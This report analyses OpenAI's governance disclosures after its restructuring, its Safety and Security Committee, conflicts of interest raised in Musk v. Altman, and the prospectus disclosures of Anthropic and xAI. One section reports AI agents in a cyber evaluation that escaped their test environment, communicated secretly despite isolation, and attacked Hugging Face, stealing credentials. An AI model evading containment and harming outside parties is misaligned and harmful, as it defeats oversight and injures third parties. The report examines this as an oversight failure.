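The promised annual public report goes well beyond the statement that Delaware requires PBCs to give stockholders every two years. The certificate of incorporation is also a gain, because OpenAI's business previously belonged to a limited liability company whose governing terms the public could not read. Anyone can order the new corporation's certificate and find the rule that directors must put the mission first on safety. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is a separate document. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise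 would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, which it is not.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gets far better access to OpenAI than the public does. Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. A 21-day notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts, and he can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI must now notify Bonta before any material change to the safety committee's powers, which might not appear on Form 990. The public would learn of such a change only if he or OpenAI chose to disclose it.

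The conflict-of-interest policy is among the documents that go to neither, and OpenAI declined to give it to WIRED. The memorandum calls for "robust" policies, but outsiders cannot check whether they are robust. It also lets the company's board decide whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his or her judgment. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The company's board may have had good reasons to consider them independent, but it has not published the standard it applies.

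Only the parties can enforce the memorandum, in San Francisco Superior Court, and they can end it by written agreement. If OpenAI never published an annual report, a member of the public could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the agreement. A future attorney general could release OpenAI from the duty. A statute would be harder to undo, because repealing it takes a public vote of the legislature.

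### The safety committee's mandate

The memorandum gave the public its first reliable description of what the Safety and Security Committee can do. It traces the committee's authority to a unanimous written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, and quotes one phrase from that consent, about "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its affiliates in developing and deploying models. The memorandum also confirms that the committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

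OpenAI has released neither the full consent nor the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) asked for both documents in its September 2026 assessment of the agreements, written by lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The coalition argues that outsiders cannot tell what the committee has to approve without the contract's wording.

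Suppose OpenAI's researchers want to test how well an unreleased model can break into computer systems. They plan to run it for a week in a closed test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. The committee's best-known power concerns releases, so it does not obviously apply here. The committee can presumably review how such tests work, because they are part of "model development". But whether the researchers need its approval before they start depends on how the contract defines an action relating to safety and security. If the definition covers only new product launches, the committee might first hear of the test after something had gone wrong.

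There could be legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A contract might describe security procedures that would help an attacker, for example, but those passages could be redacted, and a definition of "safety and security" probably wouldn't need to be. California's attorney general is supposed to have the contract, so someone outside OpenAI can hold the company to it. But he has many other duties, and outside specialists who might notice a weak definition can't see the contract.

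### Two delays

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's challenge to OpenAI's change of structure. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

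Kolter's testimony counts in OpenAI's favour. He gave it in court, and a committee that existed only for show would be unlikely to delay a product at a company under heavy commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, marked the company compliant on this term because of his testimony. However, it is not known which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result would fit Kolter's description as well as a two-month wait for better safeguards. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has only made requests that were easy to meet.

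Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests otherwise. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so it would be unfair to read his answer as denying the committee's authority. But the description is odd, because the nonprofit's main remaining power over the company is a veto on safety grounds.

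### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the account that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's reports and press coverage, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing internal credentials. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

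OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

These decisions concerned safety and security, the one area where the agreements put the mission above profit and kept the nonprofit in charge, so it matters whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. It has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes or had a say in restarting the tests.

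If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the risk, and the foundation might need different directors or more expert staff. If it didn't know, the company needs a rule about what it must report to the committee and how quickly. The memorandum gives Kolter the right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive all the safety information the board receives. But if a warning never left the research team, the board would not have received it, and Kolter could have remained unaware of it without anyone breaching this term.

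Publishing the contract would show whether OpenAI's researchers had a duty to inform the committee, but not whether they did. To learn that, the public would need an account of what the committee heard and decided, which the annual report could provide.

### The first annual report

The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. It sets no date, length or list of contents. Counting from the reorganisation on 28 October 2025, the first report was due in late October 2026, though OpenAI could argue that a report for its first full calendar year would also comply. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not published one, and the company does not appear to have done so in the weeks after the anniversary. A short report could have gone unnoticed, however, because there is no fixed title or place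 of publication.

There seems to be no report to assess, so the table lists the eight topics the coalition asked OpenAI to cover and what the public can learn about each from other sources.

| Topic requested | What is already public |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI defines "safety and security" decisions | The general wording of the memorandum and certificate, but not the contract |
| When and how the committee has used its authority | Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay |
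| Money, staff and technology provided to the committee | No sign of dedicated staff; the foundation's announced hires work on grants and general operations |
| How the committee learned of safety incidents, and what it did | Its role in overseeing the Hugging Face investigation |
| How directors with two seats handle their conflicting duties | The training requirement, but no examples and no word on whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer |
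| How OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop and assist | The promise itself, in the OpenAI Charter |
| Whether the foundation's powers would survive a sale of shares to the public | The current terms of the Class N shares |
| How the company's board decides that a director is independent | The memorandum's general test, but not the board's standard or the committees' membership |

The coalition's list of eight topics goes beyond what the memorandum requires. OpenAI could publish a glossy account of its grants, its medical research and the number of people who use ChatGPT, cover none of the eight topics, and still plausibly claim that it had demonstrated progress toward its mission. The attorneys general could have avoided this weakness in the drafting by including a short list of required contents. Form 990 has its faults, but every charity that files it must answer the same questions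 each year.

### What outside assessors could verify

Not For Private Gain's September assessment covers 20 commitments. It marked five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Three were potentially noncompliant, and the remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Even with the full text of the agreements, people who follow OpenAI closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, and for one of those they relied on testimony from an unrelated lawsuit.

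The assessment's criticism that OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the foundation's board was soon out of date. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to that board alone. This left two nonprofit-only directors out of eleven. The appointment fits Delaware's description of the commitment, under which at least two directors, including the committee's chair, would be off the company's board within a year. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. On a strict reading, this might have required someone already on the board in October 2025 to give up a seat at the company, though even critics have not pressed the point.

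The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded OpenAI a year after the agreements, accepts that the appointment met the minimum. It calls the timing "last minute", which is harsh given that OpenAI acted seven weeks early. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly wrote the report card. The website describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the sentence it quotes from that letter, about insufficient safeguards for independent oversight, closely matches a press release in which EyesOnOpenAI announced its letter to him that month. In the release, the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to evaluate whether its governance protected against conflicts.

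The report card is best read as a campaign document. For example, it claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to provide the foundation with the services and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and that paragraph does not mention the committee. The report card's criticism of the overlapping boards is sounder, because anyone can check the two lists of directors.

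### The attorney general sues

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state could bring these claims against a company that had never signed an agreement with it. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

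The allegations most relevant to disclosure concern what OpenAI told the public and investigators. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. California Attorney General Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September, and he alleges that OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

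OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

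If Bonta's account is right, private disclosure to a regulator was less dependable than the memorandum suggested. His office was entitled to quarterly meetings with senior staff and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet it had to use subpoenas and still did not get the detail it wanted. A regulator can also add to what the public knows, since without an investigation the public would not have known that there were 80 incidents rather than 27. The attorneys general of fifteen other states, led by Iowa, have no agreement with OpenAI. In a letter about the hack, they asked the company to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

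On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside research groups would begin working inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that cover the assessors' conflicts of interest and the publication of their findings. OpenAI adopted these protocols voluntarily, and they give outsiders a view of its models that the restructuring agreements did not require. Releasing the board consent and the committee's contract would take far less effort than arranging these assessments.

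## Conflicts of interest at OpenAI that came out in court

OpenAI reported on its tax returns that it had a conflict-of-interest policy, but it declined to give WIRED the text. Its 2025 memorandum with California did not require it to publish one. In the spring of 2026, Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, revealed some of the investments that such a policy should cover. Elon Musk's lawyers could use the suit to obtain private financial papers and question OpenAI's leaders under oath.

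### How the lawsuit ended

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He claimed Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. OpenAI and Microsoft replied that Musk had supported the move to a for-profit company and wanted sole control of it.

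On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they applied a three-year limit and did not rule on the merits. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

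The verdict therefore didn't settle whether anyone at OpenAI broke a conflict-of-interest rule. Altman and Brockman confirmed a number of facts under oath, and an appeal about deadlines would not change those. Musk's side claimed that the facts amount to self-dealing, which Altman rejects. Musk controls a competing AI company. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during his cross-examination, according to the newsletter Tech Brew.

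### Altman's stakes in nine companies

On 12 May Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Their listed values at the end of 2025 totalled more than $2 billion. According to Reuters, the largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. The other six were the chip maker Cerebras, the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio, and Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

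People already knew that Altman was a prolific investor. Fortune (2024), citing Business Insider, had reported that his portfolio included over 400 companies and was worth $2.8 billion. The court list was new because it showed which of those companies dealt with OpenAI. A journalist would otherwise have had to compare 400 names with OpenAI's contracts, most of which are private.

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, although he confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest through the startup incubator Y Combinator. Having no direct shares makes his outside investments matter more, because if OpenAI overpaid Helion, he would bear very little of the loss and could receive about a third of the gain. Brockman's position is almost the reverse. He testified that he had a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion, for which he had contributed no money, according to Local News Matters,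 a Bay Area news site. A bad contract could easily cost him more as an OpenAI shareholder than he gained as a part-owner of the supplier. The size of his stake was also news, because the charity's tax returns had given no such figure.

Brockman has another tie, because Altman gave him a percentage of the family office that manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, wrote in an email read out in court that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result of this arrangement". Asked about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman said "I don't know I would say it quite like that", according to The American Bazaar. Even if Brockman is independent-minded, the arrangement matters because he is an obvious person to take over when Altman stands aside from a deal, and he may own part of the same investment.

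### Helion

Helion is trying to build the first commercial fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. By late 2025 he owned roughly a third of the company. Brockman also disclosed a stake.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has received no power from Helion. The companies made another agreement in March 2026, the month Altman left Helion's board. He said he knew of that agreement but not its details.

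When Molo asked what the recusal had meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. That definition leaves Altman free to suggest a deal and argue for it. He also agreed that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power. He had been doing this while he chaired Helion, which hoped to sell energy. This is not necessarily improper, because a chief executive who knows a supplier well can be useful to a board, as long as the directors understand how much he stands to gain. Helion's spokesperson said Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

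Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, testified that a proposal for a large energy supply agreement with Helion was one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She considered Altman a friend, but she is also the mother of some of Musk's children, which is a reason for some caution about her evidence.

The most valuable proposal for Altman may have been an investment in Helion. According to press reports cited in a House Oversight Committee letter (2026), he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion. Helion's private-market valuation had been $5.4 billion. At the higher price, Altman's $1.65 billion stake would have been worth over $10 billion on paper, before Helion had sold OpenAI any electricity. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion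 channel about the investment because they worried their messages might end up in court.

### Reddit, Cerebras and Sierra

Altman was more closely involved in OpenAI's data deal with Reddit, worth $200 million according to GeekWire. The companies agreed to the deal in May 2024, soon after Reddit went public. Altman's holdings in Reddit were worth more than $600 million on its first day of trading. He took part in the negotiations, and testified that a legal threat had led to mediation, which produced the deal, and that the board wanted him involved because he knew the matter best. The board would approve the final terms, and other people were in the room with him. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Most people would probably expect recusal to include staying out of the negotiations, although the board may have had a sensible reason to send him.

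OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is much bigger, but the personal stakes are much smaller. OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras about two months after signing the California memorandum. Reuters puts the deal at $10 billion, while the *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion, perhaps because the commitment grew. Altman's holding in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. According to Glitchwire, a little-known technology site, Brockman had about 78,000 shares, worth $14.4 million at Cerebras's May 2026 IPO price. Cerebras's website also listed OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and former director Ilya Sutskever as investors.

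Altman said in general terms that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. It is unclear whether Brockman and D'Angelo recused themselves from the Cerebras contract. Brockman was asked about 2017, when he and Altman invested in Cerebras while pressing for OpenAI to make a deal with it, and he said the overlap "wasn't something on my mind". His answer is quite a good reason to require executives to fill in a disclosure form every year.

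The coalition EyesOnOpenAI called the Cerebras ties "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to California's attorney general, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. This goes too far, because Altman's Cerebras stake is less than a thousandth of his estimated $4 billion fortune and so an unlikely reason to commit OpenAI to a contract of that size. But he and the others could still have had a duty to declare their stakes. The coalition argues that the stakes triggered both OpenAI's own policy and section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which governs self-dealing by charity directors. Section 5233 may not apply, because it covers transactions to which the charity itself is a party, and OpenAI's company normally buys the computing. Outsiders can't check whether the stakes triggered the policy.

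Much less is known about Sierra. Bret Taylor is its chief executive and also chairs OpenAI's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card* describes Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The *Report Card* doesn't give the partnership's price or terms, say whether Taylor recused himself, or include OpenAI's response to the criticism. Taylor's two jobs were public long before the trial, so the useful missing facts are what each company gets from the partnership and who approved it for OpenAI.

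### What Congress and the states asked for

On 8 May, during the trial, the House committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman. The House Oversight Committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money had gone into startups in ways that artificially inflated their value. It asked OpenAI to provide the following by 22 May:

- a briefing from a senior legal officer on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts;
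- all documents and communications since 2015 about that audit committee;
- all current and previous conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

Comer made a request and did not issue a subpoena. He did not specifically ask for a list of Altman's investments or of OpenAI's deals with those companies, but the audit committee's papers would probably include both.

In the letter, Comer also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had known little about his investments. According to the report, his lack of disclosure "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Yet on its Form 990 for 2023, OpenAI reported that it required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year. Both accounts could be true. Altman may not have completed the required disclosures, or the policy may have defined an interest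 so narrowly that he could leave out most of his portfolio, but the form doesn't show which happened.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked it to review OpenAI's filings especially strictly when the company sold shares to the public, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", an allegation that did not come from an investigation. Their main concern was public employees' pensions. They argued that state funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI once pooled investment funds included its shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined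 to comment.

EyesOnOpenAI later wrote to the SEC as well. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, argued that the agency should pause the share sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. (The investigation that 42 attorneys general opened in June 2026 is a different matter. It concerns user safety, data and children, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.)

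### Which paper would have revealed each deal

Publishing OpenAI's conflict policy would almost certainly not have exposed these deals, because a policy contains rules, not the names of investments. Two other documents would contain the facts. A register of interests lists what each director and officer owns and which posts they hold elsewhere. A transaction record lists the organisation's deals with companies in that register, who declared an interest, which steps they stayed out of and who approved the terms. OpenAI probably has most of this material already, since it described yearly disclosure forms and oversight by its Audit Committee in its 2024 return.

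The table shows what a reader could have learned from each paper and from Schedule L, the part of the charity's return that covers dealings with insiders.

| Deal | Conflict policy | Register of interests | Transaction record | Schedule L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion power agreement, 2024 | Nothing about the deal | Altman's shares and chairmanship, and Brockman's shares | The agreement, and the limits of Altman's recusal | Nothing |
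| Reddit data deal, 2024 | Nothing about the deal | Altman's shares | The deal, and why the board let him negotiate | Nothing |
| Cerebras computing contract | Nothing about the deal | The holdings of Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, if small stakes count | The contract, and whether each of them stood aside | Nothing |
| Sierra partnership | Nothing about the deal | Taylor's job and any shares | The terms, if the record covers partnerships as well as purchases | Nothing |

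A register would have been enough to raise questions about any deal the companies announced. Anyone could have read about the Reddit partnership, looked up Reddit in the register and found Altman's name. For a confidential agreement, the public would have needed the transaction record. Cerebras, the supplier, made some of this information public when it disclosed the ties in its filing for a share sale, but such a filing is available only when the other company is going public.

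The register and the record of transactions would both need careful drafting. Altman reportedly approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which he is an investor through his family office, about putting data centres in orbit with OpenAI. A register that covered only shares in a person's own name would leave out that interest, and any part of it that Brockman has through his percentage of the family office. A record of only completed transactions would omit the $500 million Helion proposal if OpenAI turned it down. It would also omit Altman's approach to the board in 2022, when his influence on the relationship may have been greatest.

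Under the current rules, Schedule L does not cover any of these deals, because it leaves out the for-profit company's contracts. The trial did not show that OpenAI had filled it in incorrectly. Even if the charity itself had signed with Helion, Altman's stake of roughly a third would have fallen just short of the schedule's 35% ownership threshold, although Brockman's shares could conceivably have raised the total above it. The known stakes in Cerebras are far below 35%. To cover these deals, the IRS would have to extend the schedule to companies the charity controls and lower the ownership threshold.

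Publishing the policy would still have been worthwhile, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can judge the testimony. If the policy only kept interested officers out of the final decision, then by his own account Altman followed it on Helion and Reddit, and critics could reasonably complain that the rules were weak. If it also prohibited proposing or negotiating such deals, he would have needed the board's permission for both, and the next question would be whether he got it. Whether Altman and Brockman had to declare their holdings in Cerebras depends on the policy's threshold. They probably would not have had to if it counted only holdings above 1% of a company, but both would have had to if the threshold was $10,000.

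OpenAI publishes a policy on how staff can raise concerns, which lists "self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships" among the things to report. An outsider would still need the policy that defines those terms. They would also need the version in force when Altman first recommended Helion in 2022, because OpenAI appears to have tightened its procedures after the 2023 crisis. Comer's request for previous policies as well as the current one would have covered both versions.

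## Anthropic and xAI: from private rules to a public prospectus

Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were never charities, so they filed no Form 990, and no attorney general supervised their assets on the public's behalf. For years, anyone who wanted to know how they were run could order a founding document from a state office and read whatever else the companies chose to post. In 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, as did SpaceX, the rocket maker that owns xAI. The sales brought both companies under the disclosure rules of federal securities law.

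### What Anthropic chose to publish

Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in a 2023 post on its website, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), and it wanted someone other than investors to choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T. Those shares let the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect some of the directors and eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

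Anthropic published this voluntarily but was vague about the most important condition. It said "failsafe" provisions would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It did not say how large the supermajority had to be, which largely determines whether the trust could resist investors who disliked its choices.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the following weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A large investor could ask to see the documents behind that answer, but everyone else had to take his word for it.

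Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had suggested that the trust might be powerless. To check, he ordered Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from Delaware. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the only moderately important new information was the voting thresholds for changing the trust's arrangements. His other concerns still stood "in some form", though he counted the absence of anything bad as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

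Willison (2026), a software developer who had been tracking changes in OpenAI's mission statement, used Stein-Perlman's copies of the certificates to do the same for Anthropic. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that with "the long term benefit of humanity".

The trust agreement was still private in October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted that the trust did not have to make any public filings about the agreement. The certificate in force at the time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Its only procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that the means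 of dismantling the trust must be in the private agreement.

Another private contract, the investors' rights agreement, probably gave some powers to the director elected by preferred stockholders. Earlier versions of the certificate had required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, but only a separate, unpublished agreement listed those decisions.

### How xAI's change of status came to light

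Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Nevada's records showed the company had given up this status by 9 May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

A company may stop being a benefit corporation if its shareholders agree, and few of xAI's shareholders were outsiders. But the change went unnoticed for about fifteen months, until a news organisation reported it. The filing was on a public state register all that time, but the register doesn't alert anyone when a document changes, so people could reasonably have gone on describing xAI as a company with a legal duty to the public.

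### What securities law requires

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and its management. Directors and others who sign the registration statement can be liable to investors if it contains a material falsehood, so a description of a trust in a prospectus deserves more weight than the same description in a blog post.

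An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K sets out most of the required contents. Under Item 601, the company must attach its full charter and bylaws as exhibits, along with contracts material to its business and documents that define shareholders' rights. It may black out terms in a material contract if they are both immaterial and of a kind it treats as confidential. Since 2019, companies have not needed the SEC's advance permission to do this, though SEC staff can ask for the unredacted text. The exception does not cover the charter or bylaws.

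Item 404 covers related-party transactions. The company must describe any actual or proposed deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest. It must name the person and normally give the value of their interest. In an S-1, the disclosures go back about three years. The company must also describe how it reviews and approves such deals.

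Item 407 requires the company to name the directors it considers independent. If the board considered other relationships when deciding whether a director was independent, the company has to describe them, though only by category or type.

The stock exchange adds its own conditions. Nasdaq, for example, requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, and to disclose any exemption the board grants to a director or executive officer. The table compares a private Delaware company with a listed one.

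| Document or fact | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Public, from the state | Public, as an exhibit |
| Bylaws | Private | Public, as an exhibit |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Private | A public code of conduct, and a description of how the company reviews insiders' deals |
| Deals with insiders | Private | Public above $120,000 if the insider's interest is material |
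| Safety committee's mandate | Private | No specific duty to publish |
| Trust or shareholder agreement | Private | Public if it is a material contract or defines shareholders' rights, with some terms possibly blacked out |

If OpenAI had been a listed company, Item 404 would have required it to disclose some of the deals that came out in court. Given the size of Altman's stake in Helion, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to disclose a power agreement with Helion worth more than $120,000. It might also have had to disclose the proposed investment in Helion if that was still under discussion when OpenAI filed. OpenAI would also have needed to consider whether Taylor had a material interest in the Sierra partnership.

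The SEC's rules might not have required disclosure of the Cerebras contract. An insider does not have an indirect material interest merely because he owns part of the other company, as long as all the insiders together own less than 10% of it. Altman's and Brockman's known holdings in Cerebras were far below that. The 10% limit is still much stricter than Schedule L's 35% threshold, and it applies to the business that signs the contracts.

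A listed company must also report changes far sooner than a charity does on Form 990. It has four business days to disclose a charter or bylaw amendment or a director's departure.

### What Anthropic's filing showed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Reuters obtained a copy and described the founders' planned voting power in late September, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts. Anthropic released the public version on 26 October.

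Anthropic describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company has five classes of common stock, and the classes that matter most for control carry no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
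| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

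The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the election of three of the seven directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven founders can determine the result. If four founders want to re-elect a director whom the other three and every outside shareholder oppose, the Class F share gives that director 50.1% of the vote. Each founder's Class A shares carry about another 1.6%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the four add about 6.4%. The director wins by 56.5% to 43.5%.

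The Class F share follows the split among Class A votes if the founders can't reach a majority, and it disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still control the Class F vote. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Without the Class F share, keeping that pledge would have reduced their influence over the company.

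The prospectus also answered some older questions about the trust. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final version. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. The trustees are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

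Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of the four CVs, though Stubbs advises the government on national security, and we can't tell from them how the four would vote on a safety question. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complained that the company had played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety.

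The prospectus also disclosed insiders' financial interests. Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them, worth $280 million at the eventual offer price. Daniela Amodei's total included options and stock units held by her husband. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. OpenAI has disclosed far less about its leaders' stakes. However, the ownership table covers only shares in Anthropic, so a director's investment in one of its suppliers would appear in the prospectus only if it led to a reportable transaction.

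Amazon and Google, the two largest suppliers among Anthropic's shareholders, are a borderline case under Item 404. Both sell Anthropic computing capacity, and after the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Item 404 treats anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares as a related party, but Class N shares normally have no votes. Share ownership alone might therefore not have required Anthropic to report its dealings with either company as insider transactions. Investors would still need to know about such large contracts, and Zinner worked out from the final prospectus how Google's share purchase reduced the financing it had promised Anthropic.

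### A vote on delaying a model

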